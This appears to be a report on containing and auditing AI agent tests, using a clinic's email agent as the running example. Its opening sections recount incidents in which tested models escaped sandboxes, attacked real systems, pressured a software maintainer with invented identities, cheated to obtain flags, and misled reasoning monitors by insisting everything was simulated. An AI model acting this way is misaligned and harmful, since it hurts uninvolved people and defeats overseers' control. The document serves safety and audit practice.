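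OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The company now requires such monitoring whenever it tests a model that has tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also adding two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk work. After the most serious alerts, staff are to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

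Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May 2026, during an exercise run by Irregular. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the internet connection was again unintended and that the fictional target again shared a real company's name. The model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July, but Google did not publicly confirm the incidents until 18 September, after a newspaper had reported them. Google says that its security team has contacted the affected parties and that Irregular has changed its testing processes. Sabin also mentions a similar breach involving Meta's models.

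The UK institute AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

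This went on from 25 to 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. The institute ended all the runs within about an hour. Later that day it disabled access to the models and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It also notified GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing. AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online, and had no live monitoring designed for the test. It admits it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Its testers will now have to justify each use of the internet, and the institute is adding finer network controls and live monitoring.

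### A contained test, stage by stage

A test of the clinic's email agent is much less dangerous than these exercises, but it should go through the same stages. The last column of the table shows where each stage was weak or missing in 2026.

| Stage | What the tester does | Record to keep | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scope | Lists the systems and actions that the agent may use, and forbids the rest | The signed scope and the exact instructions to the agent | Anthropic, AISI |
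| Inventory | Traces every system that the agent can reach, directly or through another service | A dated list with an owner for each system | OpenAI |
| Isolation check | Tries to get out of the sandbox before the evaluation starts | Each attempt, its result and the configuration | Anthropic, Google |
| Test credentials and synthetic data | Creates accounts that work only in the test, and invents the patients | The accounts, their expiry dates and the method for making the data | OpenAI, where many runs shared one credential |
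| Outside logging | Records network traffic, database access and email on machines that the agent cannot change | Independent records with matching clocks | No reported failure |
| Live watching | Follows the runs, under a rule for stopping them | Every alert, the response, the time and the person who decided | OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI |
| Sealing | Moves transcripts and logs to protected storage when a run ends | A list of all runs, including aborted ones, with a digital fingerprint of each file | No reported failure |
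| Scoring | Grades the outcome and looks for forbidden actions on the way | Scores, the scorer's version and any disputed cases | OpenAI |
| Notice | Tells everyone whom the test affected | Each message, its recipient, the time and the reply | OpenAI, in the Medicare breach |

Anthropic now advises testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and not as facts about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone has misconfigured the network, the instruction still holds, but the statement of fact becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat a real website as part of the test. Instructions alone are weak protection, however. When Anthropic reran moments from the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the test's scope stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time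 if it was three turns old.

**Inventory and isolation.** In OpenAI's case, the route to the internet ran through another service, so a list of the sandbox's own connections would have missed it. For the clinic, the equivalent might be a test record server that forwards messages to a real laboratory. The tester should also look up every invented company, domain and email address, since two of Irregular's fictional companies shared names with real ones. To check isolation, the tester should try to get out of the sandbox, because a configuration file only shows the intended setup. OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested and validated, so a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first is worth adding even if the check succeeds.

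Before the run, the tester should confirm that the task can be solved within the scope and that the abort command works. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face breach, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. AISI found that in some runs the prompt had wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, although agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. A solvable task gives an agent less reason to go outside the scope, and a working abort command lets it stop instead. Anthropic's January incident might have ended early if someone had tested that command.

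A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the agent kept writing that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The reasoning helped in the incident with the internal research model, which the monitor caught only where the model had written about the harm. It makes sense to run a monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to add network alerts, since AISI's first warning came from its network traffic.

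The stop rule should name a person with the authority to end the test and make stopping the default when nobody can explain an alert. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. Stopping also takes preparation. OpenAI began ending the runs on 19 July and by 23 July had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down. It then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building a tool that can halt tests across the company.

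The tester should seal the evidence before scoring begins, so that nobody can later suspect that someone altered a transcript to fit the score. The scorer then works on a copy and should treat a correct answer obtained outside the scope as a violation. Most of the OpenAI agents on the message board already had the right flag through cheating, and OpenAI's scorer did not check whether an agent had found it by the intended method. A score from such a test overstates the skill it is supposed to measure and gives no sign that anything went wrong.

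Before the first run, the tester needs a list of contacts to notify if something goes wrong and a deadline for notifying them. Anthropic notified the organisations in its first three incidents within three days of discovering the incidents, while OpenAI took 29 days in the Medicare case. But most of the delay in Anthropic's incidents came before discovery, as it did in the Medicare case, while transcripts from January and April went unexamined.

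### Realism against containment

The most contained test is also the least like real use, so testers have to decide how much realism they need. The clinic has roughly four options.

| Setting | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic copy: invented patients in a closed system | Mix-ups between patients, forbidden tool calls and how often they occur | How the agent copes with untidy real records | An overlooked network connection |
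| Read-only access to real records | Whether the agent finds the right result in real data | Whether its orders, emails and changes would be correct | Patient data enters the transcript and could leave through another tool |
| Staged replica: the real software with test accounts and undeliverable email | The whole chain of actions, including errors and retries | How people respond, and anything that has changed in the live system since the copy | A leftover link or password to the live system |
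| Live system | Actual performance, including other people's reactions | Rare failures, because few runs are affordable | Real harm |

The argument for live access is that closed tests leave things out. AISI gave its agents the internet because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. With that access, an agent tried to manipulate real people in a way AISI had never seen before. But the maintainer and the other targets had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and human vigilance made the difference.

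The main difficulty with replicas is that an agent may notice that it is in one. Anthropic built a simulation based on its own incidents and AISI's, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly written that the situation was fake in some way. The program running the simulation was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. A buyer may learn something from the ranking of the models, but the percentages are poor estimates of what would happen in real use. A tester still cannot dismiss the harmful runs as play-acting, because when Mythos 5 attacked real systems, it had also written that it was in a simulation.

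Test environments that are only partly closed off from the internet need as much scrutiny as open ones. For example, OpenAI's package service let agents install software without going online themselves, but the agents used it to get out of the test environment.

The clinic should combine settings. With synthetic patients, it can run the agent thousands of times at little risk, which is the only practical way to find a mix-up that happens once in 500 attempts. A replica can then show whether orders and emails work with the real software. Read-only access would show how the agent handles real records, provided that the clinic has the right to use them for testing and has removed the agent's other routes to the outside. A live trial should come last, with a doctor approving each message, and only for questions that can't be answered in the other settings.

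### What to require of an outside test builder

Outside firms can offer a wider range of tests than a developer could build alone, but one firm's mistake can affect all its clients. Irregular told Sabin that the same security issues led to the Gemini incidents and those at other developers. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. They may also have had different understandings of whether agents should be online. Sabin describes the tests as typically connected to the internet, but Irregular said the Gemini model was not supposed to have access.

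Anthropic had paid too little attention to this area. Before July it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had ended, and it says that its security work had missed outside firms' tests "above all". It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which Anthropic also follows itself. A firm should:

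- run tests in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model, and keep the access keys outside it
- verify this setup before every evaluation
- let the model look for ways out beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds
- confirm that each task is solvable
- state the permitted targets, actions and network limits in every prompt
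- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the scope.

If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the firm first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted limits.

These practices would probably have prevented the incidents in Irregular's tests, but they deal mainly with prevention. The published list sets no deadline for telling the developer or outsiders about an escape, and no period for keeping logs. A contract should set both, give the developer the right to inspect the environment and read the network logs, and require the firm to warn its other clients about any fault it finds that could affect them. Each stage also needs one named owner, because Anthropic and Irregular could each have checked the connection and neither did.

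A developer that controls its evaluator too closely could make the result less independent. Most of these duties avoid that problem because they govern only the environment, and the evaluator still chooses the tasks and scores them. The requirement that tasks be solvable comes closest to interfering, since a developer could use it to have hard tasks removed. The evaluator can guard against this by keeping its own proof that each task has a solution.

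The clinic has less bargaining power than Anthropic and probably can't try to break into a vendor's sandbox. It can still ask for the dated isolation check, the list of systems the agent can reach, the name of the person who can stop a run, and a written promise to tell the clinic if anything gets out.

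## What an audit trail must record to settle a claim

Suppose the clinic has told its patients that "a doctor approves every email the agent sends". When the specialist receives the wrong patient's results, people will ask whether that claim was true. The clinic could have millions of lines of logs and still be unable to answer, because nobody decided beforehand which entries would count as proof. It is safer to design an audit trail by starting with the claims it may have to settle.

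### What makes a claim auditable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the agent has to meet, and which version of it
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which an auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule for getting from those records to a verdict.

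The claim "Our agent is safe" specifies none of the items on Zhao's list. Zhao adapted the list from professional assurance work, where, before accepting a job, an auditor checks that suitable criteria exist and that the evidence can be obtained. Agreeing on the rule in advance also stops either side from changing it once the records have been produced.

Many claims take the form "every action of this kind met the policy". For these, Zhao defines three verdicts:

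- The claim is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action violated the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
- Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

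One bad email is enough to contradict such a claim, but supporting it means accounting for every email the agent sent.

### A worked case: the March emails

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email", without naming a policy, period or record. The auditable version is that every external email the agent sent with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7.

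P-7 requires a grant for each such email. A grant is a permission issued by the firm's authorisation server, which is separate from the agent. It must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if the file does. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, and the authorisation server logs the grants. Every external email must pass through the mail gateway, which logs each delivery and independently calculates the attachment's hash.

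| Evidence | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | The agent may email any address, and its set-up includes an approval step | March claim undecidable, since a configuration doesn't record emails |
| Email tx-19 | The server logged a user's approval of the grant at 10:02:11. The agent logged the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway delivered it a second later. All three agree on the recipient and the hash | This email complied |
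| Email tx-23 | The agent's log has a confirmation from its own chat window but no grant. The gateway delivered the email. The server's log is complete for the period and has no matching grant | This email violated P-7, so the March claim is contradicted |
| Email tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage | Undecidable for this email |
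| A fourth email | The gateway delivered four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows three. People also use the account | Undecidable for this email |

The tx-23 verdict is justified even though someone using the account "alvarez" apparently clicked to confirm. The agent's entry lists the recipient and the attachment's hash beside the confirmation, but the agent's own software wrote that entry, so it shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under that account. No independent record shows what was on the screen, or whether the attachment changed between the click and the sending. A grant provides the missing evidence because a separate server ties it to one recipient and one file before the email goes out. If the agent swapped the file afterwards, the hashes would no longer match. AIMS, a draft internet standard on agents' identities and permissions,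 similarly states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Zhao also proves that evidence from the agent's side alone can never fill this gap. The proof compares two versions of March. In the first, Alvarez approved this exact recipient and file; in the second, nobody did, but the agent's log contains the same entry. If the independent records don't show the approval either, an auditor sees identical evidence in both versions and has to give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version, so a sound rule can't return it in either. The proof assumes that the independent systems record accurately and that the agent's operators can't alter those systems' logs. A real auditor would have to check both assumptions.

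The verdict concerns only P-7. Alvarez may well have wanted the email sent, in which case the firm's original statement could still be true of this email in the everyday sense. A grant would also not prove that the approver had read the attachment, and Zhao lists what the approver understood among the things no record can show. Asking for approval of every email may even make people less attentive, so P-7 lets one grant cover several documents for the same recipient.

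Zhao argues that calling tx-31 a violation would be an error, because the grant may have existed before the firm lost the log. That is fair to the firm, but it also lets an operator avoid a "contradicted" verdict by losing the relevant log. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping. Unless a contract or law penalizes that failure, auditors will catch only the operators who keep careful records.

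Zhao has not yet tested the method. A proper test would plant known violations in complete records, delete some of the evidence and count the wrong verdicts.

### Claims about identity and testing

The same approach works for other common claims. To check that "the deployed agent is the one we documented", an auditor compares the versions of the model, tool definitions and approval rules recorded during actual runs with the versions in the documentation.

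Claims about test results need just as much care. Zhao examines one such claim using CatchBench, a benchmark by Zhao and others for methods that spot agents with more access than their task needs. It covers 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. Scores run from 0 to 1, and both misses and false alarms lower them. A method based on published security guidance scored 0.654 overall, only slightly more than the 0.601 scored by a rule that flags every configuration. The method's results also ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on the source. On the source where it did best, a rule that looks only at the order of declarations scored 1.000, so a high score there reflects how the dataset was built more than how well the method works. A buyer who hears that "our evaluation catches excessive access" should ask for the tested version, the result for each source and the score of a trivial rule.

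The clinic could adopt P-7 almost unchanged, but this would not explain its mix-up, because a doctor can approve an email that contains the wrong results. The clinic also needs a second claim that every lookup concerned the patient in the doctor's request. The log's contents determine whether anyone can check this claim.

### Five dimensions of a record

Nian and colleagues divide the quality of an audit record into five dimensions, each with two metrics.

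| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that have an entry. Record fidelity: the average share of the necessary fields in those entries |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record reveals. Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases |
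| Policy checkability | Did the agent comply? | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of policies that the record can decide. Audit detection latency: the time from a violation until the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions that an auditor can trace back to whoever started them. Attribution chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
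| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. Verification cost: the time it takes to check |

An invented log of the clinic's bad run illustrates the metrics. The run had five relevant actions, and a full record of each must include four fields: its name, its time, its target (a patient number or an email address) and its content (the data or the text).

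| Action | Name | Time | Target | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a patient's chart | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read the kidney results | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Try to send a first email, which a filter blocks | No | No | No | No |
| Obtain the doctor's approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Send the second email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Four of the five actions have an entry, so the action coverage rate is 4/5 = 0.8. Averaging over those four entries gives a record fidelity of (2/4 + 2/4 + 3/4 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.625.

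Now suppose that the clinic has four rules:

1. The agent opens only the chart of the patient in the request.
2. It sends email only to addresses on the referral list.
3. A doctor's approval comes before each email.
4. The text that the agent sends is the text that the doctor approved.

The log is enough to decide rules 2 and 3 if it shows every email that left the clinic. It isn't enough to decide rule 1, because no entry contains a patient number, or rule 4, because no entry contains the text or its hash. The decidability rate is 2/4 = 0.5. Adding patient numbers to the two lookup entries would raise the rate to only 0.75, but it would let the clinic settle rule 1, which is the answer it needs.

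Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the policy is undecidable however many events the log holds, because a verdict needs every required field. Omitting a single field therefore makes a whole class of rules impossible to check. Without patient numbers, for example, the clinic can't check any rule about whose chart the agent may open.

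The coverage rate can't be calculated from the log alone, because it divides by the number of actions that really took place. Lifecycle phase coverage doesn't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues also give no guidance on what score is good enough, and they deal only with rules that a program can check mechanically. A rule such as "disclose nothing that could identify the customer" would still take judgement to check even if the log had better fields.

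### What to record for each tool call

The next table combines the fields that Zhao's case, the five dimensions and the current draft standards call for. The audit trail must record blocked and failed calls as well as successful ones.

| Field | Question it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| Record and run numbers, and a correlation identifier shared with other systems | Do these entries in different logs describe the same action? |
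| Time | Did the approval come before the email? |
| Versions of the agent, model, harness and tool | Is this the agent that the vendor tested? |
| The user, and any agents in between | On whose behalf did the agent act? |
| Tool, server and operation | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments that determine the effect: patient number, recipient, hash of the text | Which chart did it open, and who received what? |
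| Grant, issuer, scope, expiry and approver | Did someone authorise this particular action? |
| Policy version and decision | Which rule applied, and did the system allow, block or hold the call? |
| Outcome, with a hash of the response | Did the action succeed, and what came back? |
| Writer of the record | Could the agent have written or changed this entry itself? |

### The draft standards

No finished standard yet covers all this, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, hosts several relevant drafts. AIMS (AI Identity Management System) has the most backing. An IETF working group adopted its predecessor, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), and replaced it with AIMS in September. Anyone can submit a draft, and two others come from individuals without the IETF's endorsement.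 Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026) specifies a log format, and Kühlewind and Birkholz's *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026) describes which parties should write which records.

Two further drafts cover the logs of AI systems in general: ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, and the European draft prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Smith (2026) writes in *Two standards, one architecture* that both serve the logging duty in Article 12 of the EU's AI Act. Zhao reviews NIST's published drafts on documenting and evaluating AI.

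| Draft | Status | What it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Working-group draft, September 2026 | Seven minimum fields for an audit record | Arguments missing; each deployer must supply its own policies |
| Sharif | Individual draft, March 2026, with an expiry date of 29 September | 11 mandatory fields, plus the tool's name and a hash of its parameters | No field for the user; authorisation optional |
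| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft, September 2026, expires March 2027 | Four record types: interactions, actions, delegations and changes in permission | Sample action record lacks arguments; field names are placeholders |
| NIST AI 300-1 | Initial public draft, July 2026 | Templates for documenting models and datasets | Whole systems left to future work, so no field for approval rules |
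| NIST AI 200-2 | Initial public draft, August 2026 | A framework for evaluating AI systems | Concerns evaluation, not the logging of tool calls |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, August 2026 | Requirements and an information model for logs | Covers AI systems in general |
| prEN 18229-1 | Out for comment since May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 | Rules for choosing which events to log, based on possible harm | Examples of events are sensor readings, accuracy and security status, not tool calls |

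The most damaging gap in the AIMS minimum is that it leaves out the arguments that determine an action's effect. It includes the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the resource and the decision, according to a summary on API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces. Zhao points out that it also includes the requested action but not the arguments. A log that met this minimum could show that the clinic's agent had permission to send an email but not who received it.

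Sharif's format records the arguments only as a hash and forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. An auditor who has the original request can hash it and check whether the two hashes match. If nobody kept the request, the auditor can't tell from the hash which patient the agent looked up. Sharif tells operators who need the raw data to store it in a separate system, linked by record number. In a dispute, that system would hold the decisive evidence, so it needs as much protection as the log. The format's optional authorisation field records the mechanism, such as an access key, but not who approved what.

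Another draft posted with the IETF would link the request someone authorised to a hash of the request the agent actually sent. This would help bind an approval to its exact arguments. The draft is compatible with the AIMS minimum.

Kühlewind and Birkholz contribute most on who should write the record. They want the tool or service that carries out an action to record the request as it arrived, instead of relying on the agent's report. An auditing service separate from the agent then signs the record and passes it on for storage. They acknowledge that this fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

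The European draft defines traceability, for the purposes of Article 12, as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The aim is to let an authority verify that the system matched the version on the market and kept to its intended purpose, but the clinic's agent could pass that check even on the day it opened the wrong chart.

NIST is also researching automated checks that compare an agent's factual claims with trusted documents and save the results as an audit trail. *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes tests of whether a source supports a claim and whether the text captures the source's full message. These tests could catch a garbled kidney result, but they might not catch the clinic's error of using the wrong patient's chart, because the summary could still match that chart.

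### Whether current agents could do this

Nian and colleagues offer three studies as evidence that good records are scarce but practical. All of them use tools that they built themselves.

The first is an automated code scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan didn't measure logging, but Nian and colleagues argue that a project that neglects basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The total is also uncertain, because only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier. When a later version of the tool scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw, it classified 615 of its own 680 findings as likely false alarms.

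The second study tested Aegis, a checkpoint that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against a set of rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review. Aegis also writes a signed record of the full arguments, the output and the decision. Across 1,000 calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Users would not notice this delay, since a model often takes seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

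These numbers make it hard to argue that logging is too slow. But they do not include the time a person takes to approve a held call, which will matter far more for a busy doctor. The 48 chosen attacks also do not show how well the checkpoint would hold up against an attacker who had studied it. Aegis records which agent made the call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it.

The third study examined what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The method slightly biases each agent's choice of words in a pattern that an auditor with the key can later detect. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers stripped out all agent identifiers, attribution accuracy was only 21.5–24.5%, though other methods reached no more than 4.2%. Accuracy this low might give an investigator a lead, but it isn't enough to assign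 blame. The method works only if someone installed it beforehand, and it can't recover a missing approval or check whether an agent broke a policy.

These studies support the claim that the components are affordable, but none of them fully audited a working system. Whether a company's records would hold up in a real dispute is still an open question.

### The model's written reasoning

A transcript often includes what the model wrote to itself while working, and investigators tend to look there first. Anthropic did so in July and accepted its models' statements that they were in a simulation. The experiments behind its later correction show how far an auditor can trust such evidence.

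Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence that way in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In one of them, it wrote that a registration page's defences against bots smelled "like the REAL internet", but it had persuaded itself otherwise by its next action. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently during the task.

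Anthropic then tested whether the stated belief was driving the behaviour. It went back to the moment before the model committed to uploading the package, added evidence that the internet was real, and let the model continue. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%, but the share in which it kept acting outside its sandbox stayed at roughly 45%. The model abandoned its original route to the upload only when Anthropic inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

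Questioning the model was not much more reliable. When Anthropic paused the transcript to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. That rose to 27% when the question described the answer as a private note the operators would not read. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it backtracked in 56% of cases and said the environment was certainly simulated.

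Written reasoning can still be valuable. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which confirmed that the assumption in its reasoning had affected its behaviour. Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. Its experiments with edited transcripts also have weaknesses, since a model that resumes halfway through a bad run may simply continue in the same way.

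An auditor can use the model's recorded reasoning to establish what the model wrote and when, and to find explanations to test. The reasoning can't establish what the model believed, and it isn't evidence that the model had permission to act. If the clinic's agent wrote "I have confirmed that this is the right patient", the auditor should check that claim against the patient number in the record server's log.

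Testing an explanation in this way requires the run's full text up to the chosen moment. Sharif's format keeps at most a hash of the reasoning, so an operator with only that log could not repeat Anthropic's experiments.

### Full logs and privacy

A complete audit trail of the clinic's agent would amount to a second copy of its patients' records, probably with more readers and weaker protection than the original. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that such trails also expose what the user wanted and how the agent reasoned. Even with the content removed, the identifier that links entries across systems still lets others follow a person's activity from one service to the next.

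Zhao recommends that independent records hold only the fields that the decision rule needs. To check for a mix-up, the clinic needs to record the patient numbers in the request and the lookup, but not the kidney results. It could replace both numbers with codes, since the auditor only has to see whether they match. An ordinary hash would be a poor code, because anyone with a list of patient numbers could hash them all and find the match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the clinic protects the key.

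Some disputes depend on content, so the clinic can't discard all of it. It can keep the full text in a separate store, open it only for a named investigation and log everyone who reads it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting sensitive details so that only a particular auditor can read them, and giving each service a different identifier for the same user where the services don't need to link their records. Each measure makes routine checks a little slower, and an auditor who has to request every document may miss a pattern that would be obvious in the full set.

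Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others. The CEN draft says that if the harm could be irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify it and trace its cause, which might take years for a missed diagnosis. A reasonable compromise is to delete the content early, keep the sparse record of codes, hashes and approvals for much longer, and suspend all deletion once someone complains. The hashes remain useful after the clinic deletes its own copy of the email. If the specialist still has it, an auditor can hash its text and compare the result with the stored hash to confirm that the agent sent exactly that text.

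Patients may also ask the clinic to erase their data. EU privacy law gives them that right, with exceptions that include records required by law and records needed for legal claims. Sharif proposes replacing the entry with a "tombstone", which keeps its number, time and place in the sequence and states the reason for the deletion. This removes the personal data, but it can make an old claim impossible to settle, and a dishonest operator could use a supposed erasure request to remove an awkward entry. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should therefore approve each deletion and keep the request that prompted it.

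## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

A log has integrity if its entries are the same now as when the system wrote them. It is complete if it has an entry for everything that happened. The usual techniques for making a log signed and tamper-evident protect only its integrity, though vendors often offer such a log as a full audit trail. If the clinic's agent sent a second email and never logged it, these techniques would show that the existing entries were unaltered but would not reveal the missing one. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes one such logging system, lists completeness as a non-goal.

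### How a hash chain works

A hash chain gives each entry a fingerprint that also depends on every entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, writes the rule as:

h(i) = SHA-256( h(i−1) ‖ JCS(e(i)) )

Here e(i) is the i-th entry and h(i) is its hash. JCS is a standard way of writing an entry so that equal entries always produce the same bytes. The sign ‖ joins the previous hash to the entry, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. The chain starts from a fixed value, h(0).

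The clinic's log might contain these three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Input to the hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01, opened chart 4417 | Start value and entry 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:02, doctor approved the email | 7c1e and entry 2 | 05ba |
| 3 | 10:03, sent the email to the specialist | 05ba and entry 3 | e92d |

If someone later changes the chart number to 4471, an auditor who recalculates the first hash gets, say, 3f60 instead of 7c1e, and knows that entry 1 was altered. Swapping entries 2 and 3 also breaks the chain, because each hash depends on the one before it.

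The chain has two weaknesses. Anyone who can write to the whole log can change entry 1, recalculate all three hashes and store the new ones, and the altered log will pass every check. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain.

A chain can also lose its newest entries by accident. Shaw tested Oathpost, a gate that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run. Oathpost saves each decision to a hash chain before returning it, and doesn't return the decision if the save fails. In 70 runs, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a database crash or a full disk, every decision that reached the requesting software was in the chain. Shaw then changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were on disk, and killed the database in each of five runs. Seven decisions that the software had received were missing from the chains, at least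 one in every run, yet all five chains passed verification. Shaw could find the losses only because the test software had kept its own list of the decisions it received.

The same tests also produced the opposite error. The chain contained 287 decisions that never reached the requesting software and 4,548 that reached it after its deadline. An entry reading "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the action took place.

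### Signatures and Merkle trees

The writer of an entry signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can rewrite the chain but can't sign the new entries. The operator, who runs the agent and its log, usually has the key and can do both. In Sharif's draft format, the optional signature uses the agent's own key. A valid signature then shows only that the entry came from the agent's side or from someone who stole the key, not that it is true.

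A hash chain is also slow to check. To prove that one entry belongs to a chain of a million, the operator may have to supply a large part of the chain. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records, whose hashes are A, B, D and F. C is the hash of A and B, G is the hash of D and F, and the top hash, H, is the hash of C and G.

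To prove that the third record is in the tree, the operator supplies only the record and two hashes, F and C. The auditor hashes the record to get D, combines D with F to get G, and combines C with G. If the result is H, the record is in the tree. This is an inclusion proof, and it doesn't reveal the text of the other records.

For n entries, an inclusion proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a million entries, that is at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A consistency proof shows that a newer tree contains all the entries of an older one, in the same order, with new entries added only at the end.

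These ideas are older than AI agents. Haber and Stornetta published a method for time-stamping digital documents in 1991, and Schneier and Kelsey described hash-chained audit logs in 1999. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach introduced a tree-based log for use when nobody trusts the party that keeps it. Auditors repeatedly challenge that party to prove that old entries are still there and that the log is consistent with its earlier versions.

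The best-known system in use is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The Go programming language protects its library of software modules with the same structure, according to *Right to History* (2026). For agents, Microsoft offers a toolkit whose audit log uses what it calls Merkle-chain integrity. Its tutorial says an agent needs a "tamper-proof" log, which is too strong a word because hashes can reveal tampering but can't prevent it.

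### Why another party must hold a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the log's latest hash at a given moment. If the clinic sends e92d to its insurer at 10:05, it can no longer rewrite those three entries unnoticed, because any change would produce a different final hash. A checkpoint that only the clinic holds doesn't give this protection, because the clinic could replace it along with the log.

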